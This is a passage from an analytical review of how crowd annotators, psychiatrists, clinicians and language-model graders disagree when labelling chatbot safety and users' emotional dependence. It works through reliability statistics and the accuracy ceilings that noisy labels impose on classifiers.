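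*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) compared annotators' backgrounds with how they labelled posts about American elections. The strongest link was between political ideology and the label "speculation", with a Cramér's V of 0.27 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Squaring V gives the share of variation in a yes-or-no label that a background trait accounts for, so ideology accounted for about 7%. For political affiliation and the label "conspiracy", V was 0.07, or about half a percent of the variation. The paper mentions 34 workers and about 3,000 label assignments. If those workers supplied all the labels, a few people who labelled many posts and had strong labelling habits could have produced much of the link with ideology.

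Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, guarded against this problem by accounting for each annotator's personal tendency to rate high or low. They reanalysed four datasets of harmful language, including D3CODE, with more than 8,000 annotators. In two of the datasets, no annotator trait had a clear effect on its own. One of these was POPQUORN, whose creators had reported demographic effects. Maurer and colleagues think accounting for individual tendencies may explain the difference. Their method is designed to discard small or uncertain effects, so the result doesn't prove that the traits have no influence.

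In one dataset, the effect of age depended on politics. Older conservatives rated posts as less hateful than younger conservatives did, while the pattern was reversed among liberals. Another apparent effect, involving Hindu annotators and posts full of slang and misspellings, arose by chance from which posts those annotators had received.

Maurer and colleagues also split the D3CODE annotators into two random halves with similar backgrounds. Care was the only trait that had a clear effect by itself in both halves. Only about half of all the effects, including those of combined traits, appeared in both. For example, Egyptian annotators seemed to react differently to abusive words in one half but not in the other. A developer who had recruited only the half with this effect might have reported it as true of Egyptians in general.

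Even a small difference between groups can still decide a borderline label. Suppose 45% of people in one country and 55% in another would call a certain user dependent. A majority of five annotators would then label the user dependent 41% of the time in the first country and 59% in the second. With 101 annotators, the figures would be about 16% and 84%. Adding annotators makes each country's label more stable but also makes the two labels more likely to conflict.

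*PluriHarms* (2026) found that predicting each person's judgement of harm worked better than predicting one consensus, though all its annotators were in the United States. Simulating whole cultures with AI looks less promising. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) divided annotators into four groups by cultural values and tested whether language models could reproduce each group's safety rating. The models did poorly even after further training, and the paper cautions against using them in place of people. Even a perfect model of this kind would give a single answer for each group, which would hide disagreement within the group.

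### Working out an annotator's private rule

Asking annotators why they chose a label takes time, and they often can't say how they really decided. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each annotator's rule from the labels, using what they call an annotator policy model.

The researchers first built a list of concepts from BeaverTails, a public dataset of user prompts and AI replies with safety labels. GPT-4o picked out words and phrases relevant to safety, and the researchers merged similar ones to get 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". A program then marked which concepts occurred in each text, usually about ten. The researchers fitted a simple model to each annotator's labels. One version uses rules such as "unsafe if the text contains A and B, or C". The other gives each concept a weight and adds up the weights. Both treat a text as safe unless the concepts in it indicate otherwise.

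In the man's case, one annotator's rule might be "dependent if the user prefers the AI to people", while another's might be "dependent if the user prefers the AI and has cancelled plans more than once". The concepts are meant to describe only what is in the text, so that a difference between two rules reflects how the annotators judged the same evidence.

The researchers tested the method on five AI models, which labelled BeaverTails replies about drugs, weapons and banned substances. Each pair of models gave conflicting labels on 10 to 20% of the samples, even when both came from the same company. The dataset has no detailed guidelines, so the conflicts could come from an unclear rule as easily as from anything resembling values.

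Oesterling and colleagues estimate from this that 3,000 to 6,000 BeaverTails labels could change if different people relabelled the data. This estimate is speculative because it applies a rate found among AI models on one type of harm to human annotators on the whole dataset.

The inferred rules correctly predicted 71 to 83% of each AI annotator's labels on new texts. The figure in the paper's summary is "over 80%", but the rules reached that level for only three of the five annotators. The version that learns explicit rules had lower recall, and for one annotator it identified only 47% of the replies the annotator had labeled unsafe.

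The researchers ran two more tests to check whether the inferred rules were correct. In the first, they told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the rules correctly showed which copy had received which instruction. In the second, they had GPT-4o edit unsafe texts to remove the concepts that a rule depended on. The annotators usually changed their labels as the rules predicted, but some edits only added a disclaimer, which could have swayed an annotator for another reason.

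The researchers then applied the method to the people who had labelled DICES. They found that some had marked a whole conversation unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Relabelling would probably not reveal this misreading. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The guidelines didn't clearly cover either case, so better wording could settle those labels.

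The evidence about values is weaker. When a user insisted that the Earth was flat, the chatbot talked kindly about nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Most Millennials labelled this unsafe, while most older raters didn't. But one conversation is little evidence of a generational difference, and the analysis covers all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded as careless. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows which annotators disagree and about what, but not why. If an annotator always labels a user dependent for preferring a chatbot, a developer would still have to ask whether she disapproves of that preference or thinks the codebook requires the label.

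### What annotators write in their own words

Annotators' comments can reveal reasons that fixed categories miss. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to judge AI-generated images for bias, violence and sexual content, and invited them to comment. The 5,372 comments covered much more than those three categories.

Fear was the most common emotion, with 233 mentions. Nearly half were about violent images, but the next largest group was about images the annotators had not marked as harmful. Some annotators found a distorted face disturbing, while others dismissed the distortion as a technical fault. Many judged the text prompt as well as the image, despite instructions to concentrate on the image. One wrote that the picture was not harmful but the prompt "definitely is." From a harmful-or-harmless label alone, a developer couldn't tell whether the annotator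 had judged the image or the prompt.

The form also asked annotators how harmful an image was to them and how harmful others would find it. On a scale from 0 to 4, men averaged 0.77 for themselves and 1.13 for others, and women averaged 0.98 and 1.21. Nobody told annotators who the "others" were, so one might have pictured a child and another a typical adult. The comments don't represent all annotators equally, since a third wrote none and 14% wrote more than 20 each.

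The same confusion could easily affect labels for emotional dependence. An annotator who reads a chatbot's clingy reply may label the user dependent because the reply bothers her. Another may think nightly chats would not harm him but could harm a lonelier person. These are inferences from a study of images, but a developer could check them with little extra work by asking annotators separate questions about the user, the chatbot's reply and the person they have in mind.

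### Attitudes to AI companionship

In the studies of DICES and D3CODE, annotators judged whether replies were unsafe and whether comments were offensive. They weren't asked whether a chatbot can be a friend or when comfort from one becomes a problem, so anything the studies suggest about emotional dependence is an inference.

Annotators within one country will probably disagree a good deal about dependence, because they did about offensiveness and safety, so recruiting people from many countries won't by itself reveal the range of views. Even people with the same professional training can have different outlooks, as the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues did.

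The direction in which a given value will shift labels is harder to predict. People who scored high on Care found comments more offensive, but one statement on that scale reads "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard." Someone who agrees strongly might worry about the man who stayed home from the dinner, or might be glad that he has something to comfort him.

Countries may not be consistently strict or lenient either. Chinese participants gave the lowest offensiveness ratings in D3CODE, averaging below 0.6, yet China's rules on companion chatbots are more protective than the American laws described earlier. This contrast is only suggestive because more than two-thirds of the Chinese participants were aged 30 to 50, which was unusual for the study, and regulations reflect what officials want rather than how ordinary people would label a conversation.

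Culture could also affect labels by shaping what annotators assume about the man's home life. An annotator in a place where most adults live with relatives may imagine that he has company at home, while one in a place where many live alone may imagine that he does too. They would then give different labels even if they had the same view of chatbots, and a sentence about his household could bring them into agreement. Translation might also cause disagreement if the word for "dependence" suggests illness in one language and ordinary fondness in another.

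To test directly whether values shape labels, researchers could give the same transcripts to many annotators in each of several countries, repeating some conversations to catch accidental errors. They would ask what the user did before asking whether it is a problem, and would give a random half of the annotators extra facts about the user's life. They would also ask every annotator, separately from any transcript, what they think of people who confide in machines. If annotators in two countries agreed about what a user had done and about the user's circumstances, but still gave different labels that matched their views on confiding in machines, that would be good evidence of a difference in values.

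## Agreement and disagreement among clinicians

A developer might hire clinicians instead of crowd workers to reduce disagreement among annotators, since psychiatrists and psychologists have treated dependent people and share a vocabulary from their training. Researchers have mostly asked clinicians to judge chatbots' replies or diagnose patients, and have seldom asked them whether a chatbot user is emotionally dependent, so the evidence on how well they agree about that is indirect.

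### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, covering ten kinds of risk (such as suicidal thoughts and delusions) at three levels of severity and three levels of directness. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and practising on examples. Each then rated all 360 replies alone on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model wrote each one.

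The table shows the intraclass correlation for one rater and for the average of all three, then each psychiatrist's mean score.

| Factor | One rater | Average of three | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
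| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every single-rater value is poor by the usual standards, including the value of 0.269 with all factors pooled. Much of the disagreement ran in one direction, with A scoring higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%.

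The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to users with hallucinations, where their scores lay 0.60 points from their average, and nearly as much about replies to users with suicidal thoughts. The paper's summary ranks suicide and self-harm first, but its figures show slightly more disagreement about hallucinations. The psychiatrists disagreed least about ADHD, at 0.46 points. The difference in disagreement between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

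Interviews after the rating suggested three outlooks. Clinician A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly content if it couldn't. Clinician B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold reply as a failure. Clinician C wanted replies to reflect the user's culture and circumstances, and to state openly what an AI can't do. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the clinicians disagree on principle, and that better calibration could not resolve the disagreement.

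### What an average of experts represents

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliable an average of several raters will be, given the reliability r of one rater and the number of raters k:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For three raters and the pooled value of 0.269, this gives 0.807 / 1.538 = 0.525, the figure Jafari and colleagues report. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about 11 psychiatrists, or 42 for boundaries alone.

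Even 11 raters are probably too few for a typical factor. The pooled calculation treats each reply's score on each factor as a separate item. All three psychiatrists scored the replies better on harm than on boundaries, which raises the pooled agreement figure but doesn't help anyone tell a good reply from a bad one. The eight factors' separate agreement values average 0.21, which would require 16 raters. The formula also assumes that the additional psychiatrists resemble the first three, who are a very small sample of the profession.

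With enough raters, the average would be a stable measure of what psychiatrists of this kind think of a reply on the whole, and a second panel would rank the replies in much the same order. The average would not show whether a reply helps the person who reads it, and it might not match any psychiatrist's opinion. For example, psychiatrist A might give a reply 4 for boundaries, which in the rubric means that it states its role clearly, while psychiatrist C gives it 2, which means that it has no disclaimer and strays into diagnosis or treatment. The average is 3, the score for a reply with a partial disclaimer, although neither psychiatrist gave it that score.

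In the Stanford HAI article *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), Jafari says that averaging disagreeing experts doesn't reach the ground truth, whether there are 3, 10 or 1,000 of them. Jafari is right about validity, but the average from 1,000 experts would still be far more repeatable than the average from three. The article also reports that when the researchers polled over 100 psychiatrists at a conference, their ratings of safety, empathy and correctness were almost evenly split. A developer who saw only the average might think most of the psychiatrists had given middling ratings.

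### Whether better instructions would help

The scores don't fit the three outlooks as neatly as the paper suggests, partly because its main text describes the harm scales in opposite ways. In the methods section, 5 is the best score on every factor, but in the results section, a higher harm score means more harm. C, whose averages were 4.73 and 4.78, is therefore described there as the psychiatrist who found the replies most dangerous. The appendix rubric supports the methods section, since a 5 for severity means "no foreseeable harm" and a 5 for likelihood means no harmful content.

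Of the three psychiatrists, C rated the replies safest but gave them the lowest marks for empathy and boundaries. B, whose outlook centres on engagement, saw more harm than A, who puts safety first. Perhaps C misread the scale, but the rating screen showed the full descriptions, and a misreading would mean C believed that most replies from well-known chatbots risked death or serious decline. The outlooks may still be real, but only one psychiatrist represented each, and the interviewers were looking for explanations of scores they had already seen.

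The largest disagreement, over boundaries, seems at least partly avoidable. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 to which A gave a 4. C explained that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The rubric has no score for a reply that recommends a doctor, makes no diagnosis and never mentions being an AI. Such a reply lacks the role statement needed for a 4, but it doesn't overstep as a 2 requires. One more sentence in the rubric could have specified how both psychiatrists should score it.

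Psychiatrists could settle such a case without agreeing on what chatbots should do, because a rater can apply a rule she would not have written. Jafari and colleagues object that one expert would have to abandon a clinical philosophy, but following a rubric does not require that. Whoever writes the rubric would have to decide whether chatbots should give their users a reminder.

The negative Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries, −0.203, doesn't show a deeper conflict either, because a negative value can simply mean that raters have different thresholds. According to the paper, it is a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But if A gave every reply a 4 and C gave every reply a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither psychiatrist's scores varied.

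The replies may also have been too similar. Four leading models at their default settings seldom produce a disastrous reply, and most harm scores were near the safe end. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between replies, so similar replies lower it. If those differences contribute a variance of 0.3, and raters and error contribute 0.8, the correlation is 0.3 / 1.1 = 0.27. With more varied replies, contributing 1.2, the same raters would reach 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.60.

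A study with a wider range of replies suggests this isn't the whole explanation. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, had a language model play vulnerable users in conversation with nine chatbots. They picked 375 exchanges spread evenly over ten levels of concern, as scored by another model, and asked 27 doctors to rate how safe each reply was from a mental health perspective. Reliability for a single doctor was still only 0.31. The correlation between two doctors was 0.41, even after the researchers adjusted for how strict each doctor was overall.

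These doctors were not necessarily psychiatrists. Only ten gave a specialty; most of those were family doctors and one was an anaesthetist. They also answered a single broad question on a ten-point slider, which left plenty of room for different interpretations. The result is good evidence that a narrow range of replies doesn't fully explain the low agreement, but it can't show that specialists with a clearer rubric would agree as little.

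Some of the psychiatrists' disagreement probably came from missing context, since they saw only one message and one reply, with no history. B described having to imagine the recipient and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." The study can't show how much of the disagreement came from inconsistency, because nobody rated anything twice. Jafari and colleagues concede in their limitations that further calibration might address some differences between the outlooks, although they conclude otherwise. The study shows that three psychiatrists can disagree badly after 90 minutes of preparation, but not how much they would still disagree with better instructions.

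### OpenAI's clinicians

The closest evidence on emotional dependence comes from OpenAI, whose psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations, including 507 on emotional reliance. They rated each reply as desirable or undesirable. OpenAI reports that they agreed 71 to 77% of the time and calls the reliability "fair".

It doesn't publish the share of replies that clinicians called undesirable, which is needed to work out how much of the agreement was due to chance. The table shows the kappa for each end of the range, assuming that two clinicians call replies undesirable equally often.

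| Share called undesirable | Chance agreement | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 77% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

"Fair" means a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 on the Landis and Koch scale and 0.40 to 0.59 on Cicchetti's, so the word is imprecise. If four replies in five were acceptable, agreement at the lower end of the clinicians' range would be barely above chance. The share of acceptable replies would also vary by model, because the clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies about emotional reliance from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Two clinicians could therefore have a different kappa for each model without changing their standards. This level of agreement also limits the score any grader could be expected to get against one clinician's labels.

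OpenAI doesn't say where in the range of agreement emotional reliance falls. Its clinicians judged only the replies, which is probably easier than deciding whether a user is dependent.

### A checklist for suicide risk

Clinicians have agreed considerably more when using a more detailed rubric. VERA-MH is an openly available test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. In a validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026), six clinicians from the company Spring Health applied the VERA-MH rubric to 90 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns. Two were psychologists, and the others were counsellors or family therapists. Three clinicians independently rated each conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot confirmed the risk and whether it guided the user to human care. For each dimension, they could rate the chatbot's behaviour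 as "best practice", as flawed but unlikely to hurt anyone, or as having "high potential for harm", or they could mark the dimension as irrelevant to the conversation.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77. All three clinicians gave the same rating in 74.7% of cases, and pairs of clinicians agreed 83% of the time. This is a much stronger result than OpenAI's 71 to 77%, because two clinicians choosing randomly among the four ratings, in the proportions these clinicians used, would agree only about 28% of the time.

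The rubric probably explains some of the higher agreement on VERA-MH. For their likelihood score, the psychiatrists estimated the probability that a user would act on harmful content, in bands such as 21 to 50%, but transcripts don't contain that information. With VERA-MH, raters can check in the transcript whether the chatbot asked at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts. Its rating form also divides the five dimensions into 30 items, each with its own guidance.

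The form also settles in advance some questions that divided the psychiatrists. For example, a chatbot that never reminds the user it is an AI gets the middle rating, meaning it is flawed but unlikely to hurt anyone. Psychiatrists A and C could both apply that rule, whether or not they agreed with it. VERA-MH's developers made these decisions after consulting clinical guidelines, outside experts and people with experience of suicidal thoughts, and inviting public comments. This is a more open way to set a standard than averaging three experts' opinions, though other experts might still have chosen differently.

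Describing the behaviour to be rated isn't enough to make a score reliable if the score combines several behaviours. The psychiatrists' most reliable factor, active listening, referred to observable behaviours such as paraphrasing and follow-up questions. Their least reliable factor, boundaries, also referred to observable behaviours, but it combined disclaimers, referrals and overstepping in one score. With a separate question about each, A and C could have agreed that a reply recommended a doctor and that it didn't mention being an AI.

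The two studies differ in too many ways to credit the rubric alone for the higher agreement. The Spring Health clinicians worked for the same company, judged only suicide risk, saw whole conversations instead of single replies, and received feedback on their agreement after every 30 conversations. The alpha of 0.77 is also pooled over dimensions, which probably raises it, since the chatbots nearly always detected risk but often failed to ask about it. Giving both rubrics to the same clinicians would allow a fairer comparison.

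In 63 of the 229 pairs where these clinicians disagreed, one chose the best rating, "best practice", and the other chose the worst, "high potential for harm". The scoring rule makes this likely because the most serious fault determines the rating for a dimension. If one clinician thinks a question about suicide was direct enough and another doesn't, the same reply can get both ratings. Bentley suggests clarifying the definitions further, especially for guiding users to human care, where the disagreement rate was 34%.

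A similar checklist for emotional dependence could ask whether the chatbot discouraged the user from seeing friends or claimed to need him. A checklist for the user's behavior would be harder to write, because clinicians broadly agree that a suicidal user should be asked about suicide but have no comparable agreement about a user who prefers his chatbot to people.

### Agreement on diagnoses

Psychiatrists also disagree about diagnoses, for which they have official criteria and much more practice. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) tested the current American manual by having two clinicians interview the same patient on separate occasions. According to *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial in the same journal, the clinicians had training in the diagnoses and a computerised checklist to prompt them.

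Agreement varied greatly between disorders. Seemüller, in the collection *DSM-5*, gives kappas of 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.40 for alcohol use disorder. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.28 for depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety. It also points out that standards have fallen since the 1970s, when leading researchers considered only kappas above 0.7 satisfactory. The DSM-5 trials called anything from 0.40 to 0.59 "good".

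Some of the low agreement in these trials comes from changes in what patients report, since a patient may feel worse on one day than another or mention something to only one doctor. Boberg and colleagues removed this source of disagreement by giving doctors identical written cases. They asked 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries to diagnose up to two of nine cases each, choosing from 30 disorders. Two doctors agreed about 55% of the time, and alpha was 0.48.

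Seniority made little difference to how much clinicians agreed. Alpha was 0.50 for psychiatrists and 0.45 for both trainees and other doctors, but this difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the effect of years of experience. Replacing junior clinicians with senior ones would probably not increase agreement much.

Agreement varied greatly with the type of case. For a typical case of bipolar disorder, 94% of doctors gave the intended diagnosis. For a case written to meet the criteria for schizophrenia but that also included obsessive symptoms, 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia. The overall alpha therefore depends on the mix of cases, and four of the nine were schizophrenia or a related disorder.

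Boberg and colleagues see the pattern as evidence that doctors interpret symptoms differently. That may be right, but ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification, already had a rule for some of these cases. It ranks disorders so that some diagnoses take precedence over others, and the doctors didn't apply the ranking consistently. Nobody had told them to use the criteria systematically. Some of this disagreement could therefore disappear if doctors followed the existing rules. Annotators of emotional dependence have no such official criteria.

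### Language models as graders

Clinicians are expensive, so developers would like language models to apply the rubrics instead. In the VERA-MH study, four models graded the same conversations as the clinicians. Their alphas against the clinicians' majority rating ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. These figures are slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the majority rating of three clinicians varies less than one clinician's rating. When Bentley added one of the models, GPT-4o, to the clinicians as an extra rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as without it, so on this task the model agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

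The models also missed cases that a safety team would want to catch. The majority of clinicians found a high potential for harm in 106 cases, and the models recognised between 82 and 90 of them. Over all comparisons with individual clinicians, GPT-4o understated serious harm 61 times and overstated it 53 times. Bentley still suggests that it leaned towards caution when it differed from clinicians, because its most common disagreement was to see serious harm in what a clinician had called best practice. Running a model again wouldn't reveal such errors, since each model agreed with its own earlier ratings at 0.92 or above.

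Weilnhammer and colleagues found that their model's scores correlated with a doctor's at 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two doctors. The model may not have better judgement. If doctors' ratings vary more from one moment to the next than the model's do, the model's will correlate better with anyone's. A model that scored whole conversations agreed much more closely, at 0.73, with Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist who had helped design the test. Whole conversations may be easier to judge, but he also knew better than the outside doctors what the scores were supposed to mean.

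The largest comparison, *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to models on safety. Human experts rated ten replies to each of 1,000 messages on seven qualities, giving 70,000 ratings, and each of four models produced the same number. The models usually gave higher scores than the experts. For example, GPT-4o scored empathy 0.82 points higher on a five-point scale. When ranking chatbots, the models agreed well with the experts on how much guidance the replies gave (intraclass correlations of 0.85 to 0.95), but less well on safety (0.26 to 0.69).

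Badawi and colleagues calculated these figures from each chatbot's average over 1,000 conversations. The high values show that a model can identify which chatbots give more guidance, but not that it can reliably grade a single reply. The low values for safety are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the experts' average safety scores for the nine chatbots ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, which left little to rank. Their guidance scores ranged from 3.07 to 4.51. By squared error, the models were closer to the experts on safety than on any other quality, presumably because models and experts both gave almost every reply a 5 for safety.

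The study also reports little about how well the experts agreed with one another. Three took part, but the reported total of 80 to 170 hours, at 5 to 10 minutes per conversation, is about enough for one expert to read each conversation once. If each conversation had only one reader, a model score that differed from the reference score may have differed only from one expert's opinion.

None of these comparisons tests how well a model recognises emotional dependence. Weilnhammer and colleagues did use a model to score whether chatbots encouraged dependence, and they report that concerning behaviour rose early and sharply when simulated users sought it. But the doctors rated only how concerning each reply was overall, so the study can't show whether they would have agreed with the model's dependence scores.

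## How disagreement limits measured accuracy

Even a classifier that always judged emotional dependence correctly would be scored as wrong wherever the developer's test labels were wrong. If one clinician supplied those labels and was right 85% of the time, the classifier would score about 85%, and no other classifier could be expected to do better. That score is the accuracy ceiling for the clinician's labels. The ceiling depends on how often annotators disagree, why they disagree, and how many of them contribute to each label.

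### When every reply has a true label

Assume for now that each chatbot reply either does or doesn't encourage dependence, and that annotators sometimes get it wrong. Each annotator is right with probability r on every reply, and one annotator's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = r² + (1 − r)²

With r = 0.85, this gives 0.7225 + 0.0225, or 74.5%. The same reasoning gives the score of a classifier whose true accuracy is a:

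expected score = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

A perfect classifier (a = 1) scores 85%. One that is right 95% of the time scores 81.5%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 78%. Errors in the labels therefore shrink a real difference of five points to 3.5. eBay's *A Surprising Pitfall of Human Judgement and How to Correct It* describes a simulation in which human judges made a true rate of 70% look like 64%. The formula gives the same figure for judges who are right 85% of the time.

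Majority votes raise the ceiling because annotators rarely make the same mistake. At least two of three annotators are right with probability r³ + 3r²(1 − r), so a perfect classifier would score 93.9% against their majority vote. It would score 97.3% against a majority vote of five.

A developer who knows only how often annotators agree can work backwards to their accuracy:

r = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

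OpenAI's clinicians agreed on 71 to 77% of replies, which implies an r of about 0.82 to 0.87. On these assumptions, a perfect grader would score 82 to 87% against one clinician, and 92 to 95% against a majority of three.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that every reply is equally hard to judge. If annotators always got 49% of the replies right and could only guess at the rest, they would again agree 74.5% of the time. But a perfect classifier would then score only 74.5%, and testing it against the majority label of three annotators would not raise its score, because a majority of random guesses is still right only half the time. Real replies probably lie between these extremes, so the ceiling against a single clinician is between 71 and 82% if clinicians agree 71% of the time, and between 77 and 87% if they agree 77%.

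### When there is no single true label

A better-informed colleague could not have resolved the annotators' disagreement about the man's preference for his chatbot, because it didn't come from mistakes. For a conversation like his, we can only ask what share of all possible annotators, p, would answer yes. A classifier does best by giving the more popular answer, which matches a randomly chosen annotator with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The ceiling on measured accuracy is the average of that larger share over all the conversations.

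If annotators are unanimous on 70% of conversations and split 60 to 40 on the other 30%, the highest possible accuracy is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 88%. The table shows how this maximum changes when more annotators vote on each label.

| Reference label | Every annotator right 85% of the time | 30% of conversations split 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 85.0% | 88.0% |
| Majority of 3 | 93.9% | 89.4% |
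| Majority of 5 | 97.3% | 90.5% |
| Majority of 101 | Almost 100% | 99.4% |

Adding annotators brings the reference label closer to the true label if one exists, but when people simply differ, it only makes it more certain which view is more common. A developer with 101 annotators could truthfully report 99.4% accuracy against the majority label, even though a randomly chosen person would disagree with the classifier in 12% of conversations.

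A clearer codebook can raise this ceiling. But where the 60–40 splits come from differences in values, the higher score would only measure how well the classifier follows the codebook, and the 40% would still disagree with its answers.

A classifier can beat the 88% if it knows whose label it has to match. It could learn that one annotator always flags a user's preference for a machine and another never does, and predict each one's label accordingly. A safety team can't do this, because it has to make a single decision about whether to send a user a reminder.

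### Whether human agreement is the ceiling

A classifier can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. Many researchers assume it can't, and so treat the agreement between annotators as the limit on a classifier's performance. In the example with r = 0.85, annotators agree 74.5% of the time, and any classifier that is right more than 85% of the time scores above 74.5% against their labels. In the example with the 60–40 splits, annotators agree on 85.6% of conversations and the best classifier scores 88%. This happens because slips or minority opinions from either annotator can lower their agreement with each other, while the best classifier's score is lowered only by those of the one annotator it is compared with.

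*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) traces how the claim that human agreement limits a system's performance survived without support. In 2017, Mayla Boguslav and Kevin Cohen looked for evidence for the claim with help from a professional literature search service. They found none, but they did find 20 systems, in six papers, that had outperformed human agreement.

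Richie and colleagues then tested the claim in simulations. Each item had a single number attached to it, and two artificial annotators labelled items "yes" or "no", with a probability of "yes" that rose smoothly with that number. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. Over 100 runs, a simple statistical model trained on the combined labels had an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators, who scored 0.58 against each other. Kappa was about 0.35 between the model and the annotators, and 0.16 between the two annotators.

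The larger-share formula explains these results well. For annotators who behave this way, it gives a ceiling of about 67.5% and a pairwise agreement of about 58.7%. The model had therefore nearly reached the real ceiling, which was nine points above the pairwise agreement that had been mistaken for it.

In a second set of simulations, Richie and colleagues gave the annotators different standards, varied their consistency, and hid from the model some of the information the annotators used. In some runs, they also added noise to the model's answers. The model still did better than human agreement in 46 of 54 combinations of these settings, including one they consider realistic. In that one, the annotators had a kappa of 0.61 and slightly different standards, and the model lacked some relevant information.

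In the first simulation, runs with higher agreement between annotators still tended to have higher model scores, with a correlation of 0.48. Low agreement is a good reason to expect a low score, but it isn't a reason to stop improving a classifier once it scores as well as people do. Richie and colleagues give an example from research on word meanings, where one team paid for a new set of annotations because it believed that models had reached the human ceiling on the existing tests.

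*Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) recommends simulating true labels and human predictions to find the highest score a dataset can support. A classifier that scores higher than a reasonable model of a human may just have learned noise in the data, so the higher score does not show that it is better. The paper judged that a widely used dataset on controversial topics was exhausted for this reason.

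Both positions can be right because they concern different circumstances. In the simulations by Richie and colleagues, the model didn't train on the test labels, so it couldn't have learned their noise. With a public dataset, many teams may test on the same few hundred items for years and publish whichever classifier scores best. The last few points of the top score may then be due to luck. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier has really exceeded human agreement should collect fresh labels.

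*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) presents a proof that accuracy against aggregated human labels can be a lower bound on accuracy against the truth. The formula for expected scores likewise implies that a classifier is at least as accurate as its score if it does better than a coin toss and its errors are unrelated to the annotators'.

### Errors that annotators and classifiers share

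That condition often fails. Imagine 1,000 replies, of which an annotator misjudges 150 and a classifier also misjudges 150. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about 22 replies, and their labels will match on about 745. If they share a mistake, such as labeling every affectionate reply as encouraging dependence, they might both be wrong on the same 100. Their labels would then match on those 100 and on the 800 that both judge correctly, for a score of 90%. A perfect classifier would score only 85%, because it would match only the 850 replies that the annotator judged correctly. The worse classifier would score five points higher, and no one could tell from the scores alone that it was worse.

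A classifier can pick up annotators' misconceptions in several ways. If it is trained on their labels, it learns their consistent errors. A developer may also prompt the classifier with the same codebook the annotators use, so any gap in the codebook misleads both. If one language model labels the test set and a similar model is tested on those labels, the two may share errors that no person would make.

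Shared errors also make annotators look more reliable than they are. Suppose every annotator misjudges the same 10% of replies and is independently right on 95% of the rest. They would agree 91.5% of the time, and a developer who assumed their errors were independent would calculate an accuracy of about 95.5%, when the true figure is 85.5%. A classifier that misjudged the same 10% could match the majority label almost perfectly, and adding annotators from the same background wouldn't reveal the problem.

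A classifier can learn the way researchers combined the labels. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski re-examined GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments that people labelled with 28 emotion categories. Five annotators read "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and chose five different sets of emotions. The dataset's creators kept any emotion that at least two annotators had picked, so the official label is "approval", which three of the five hadn't chosen.

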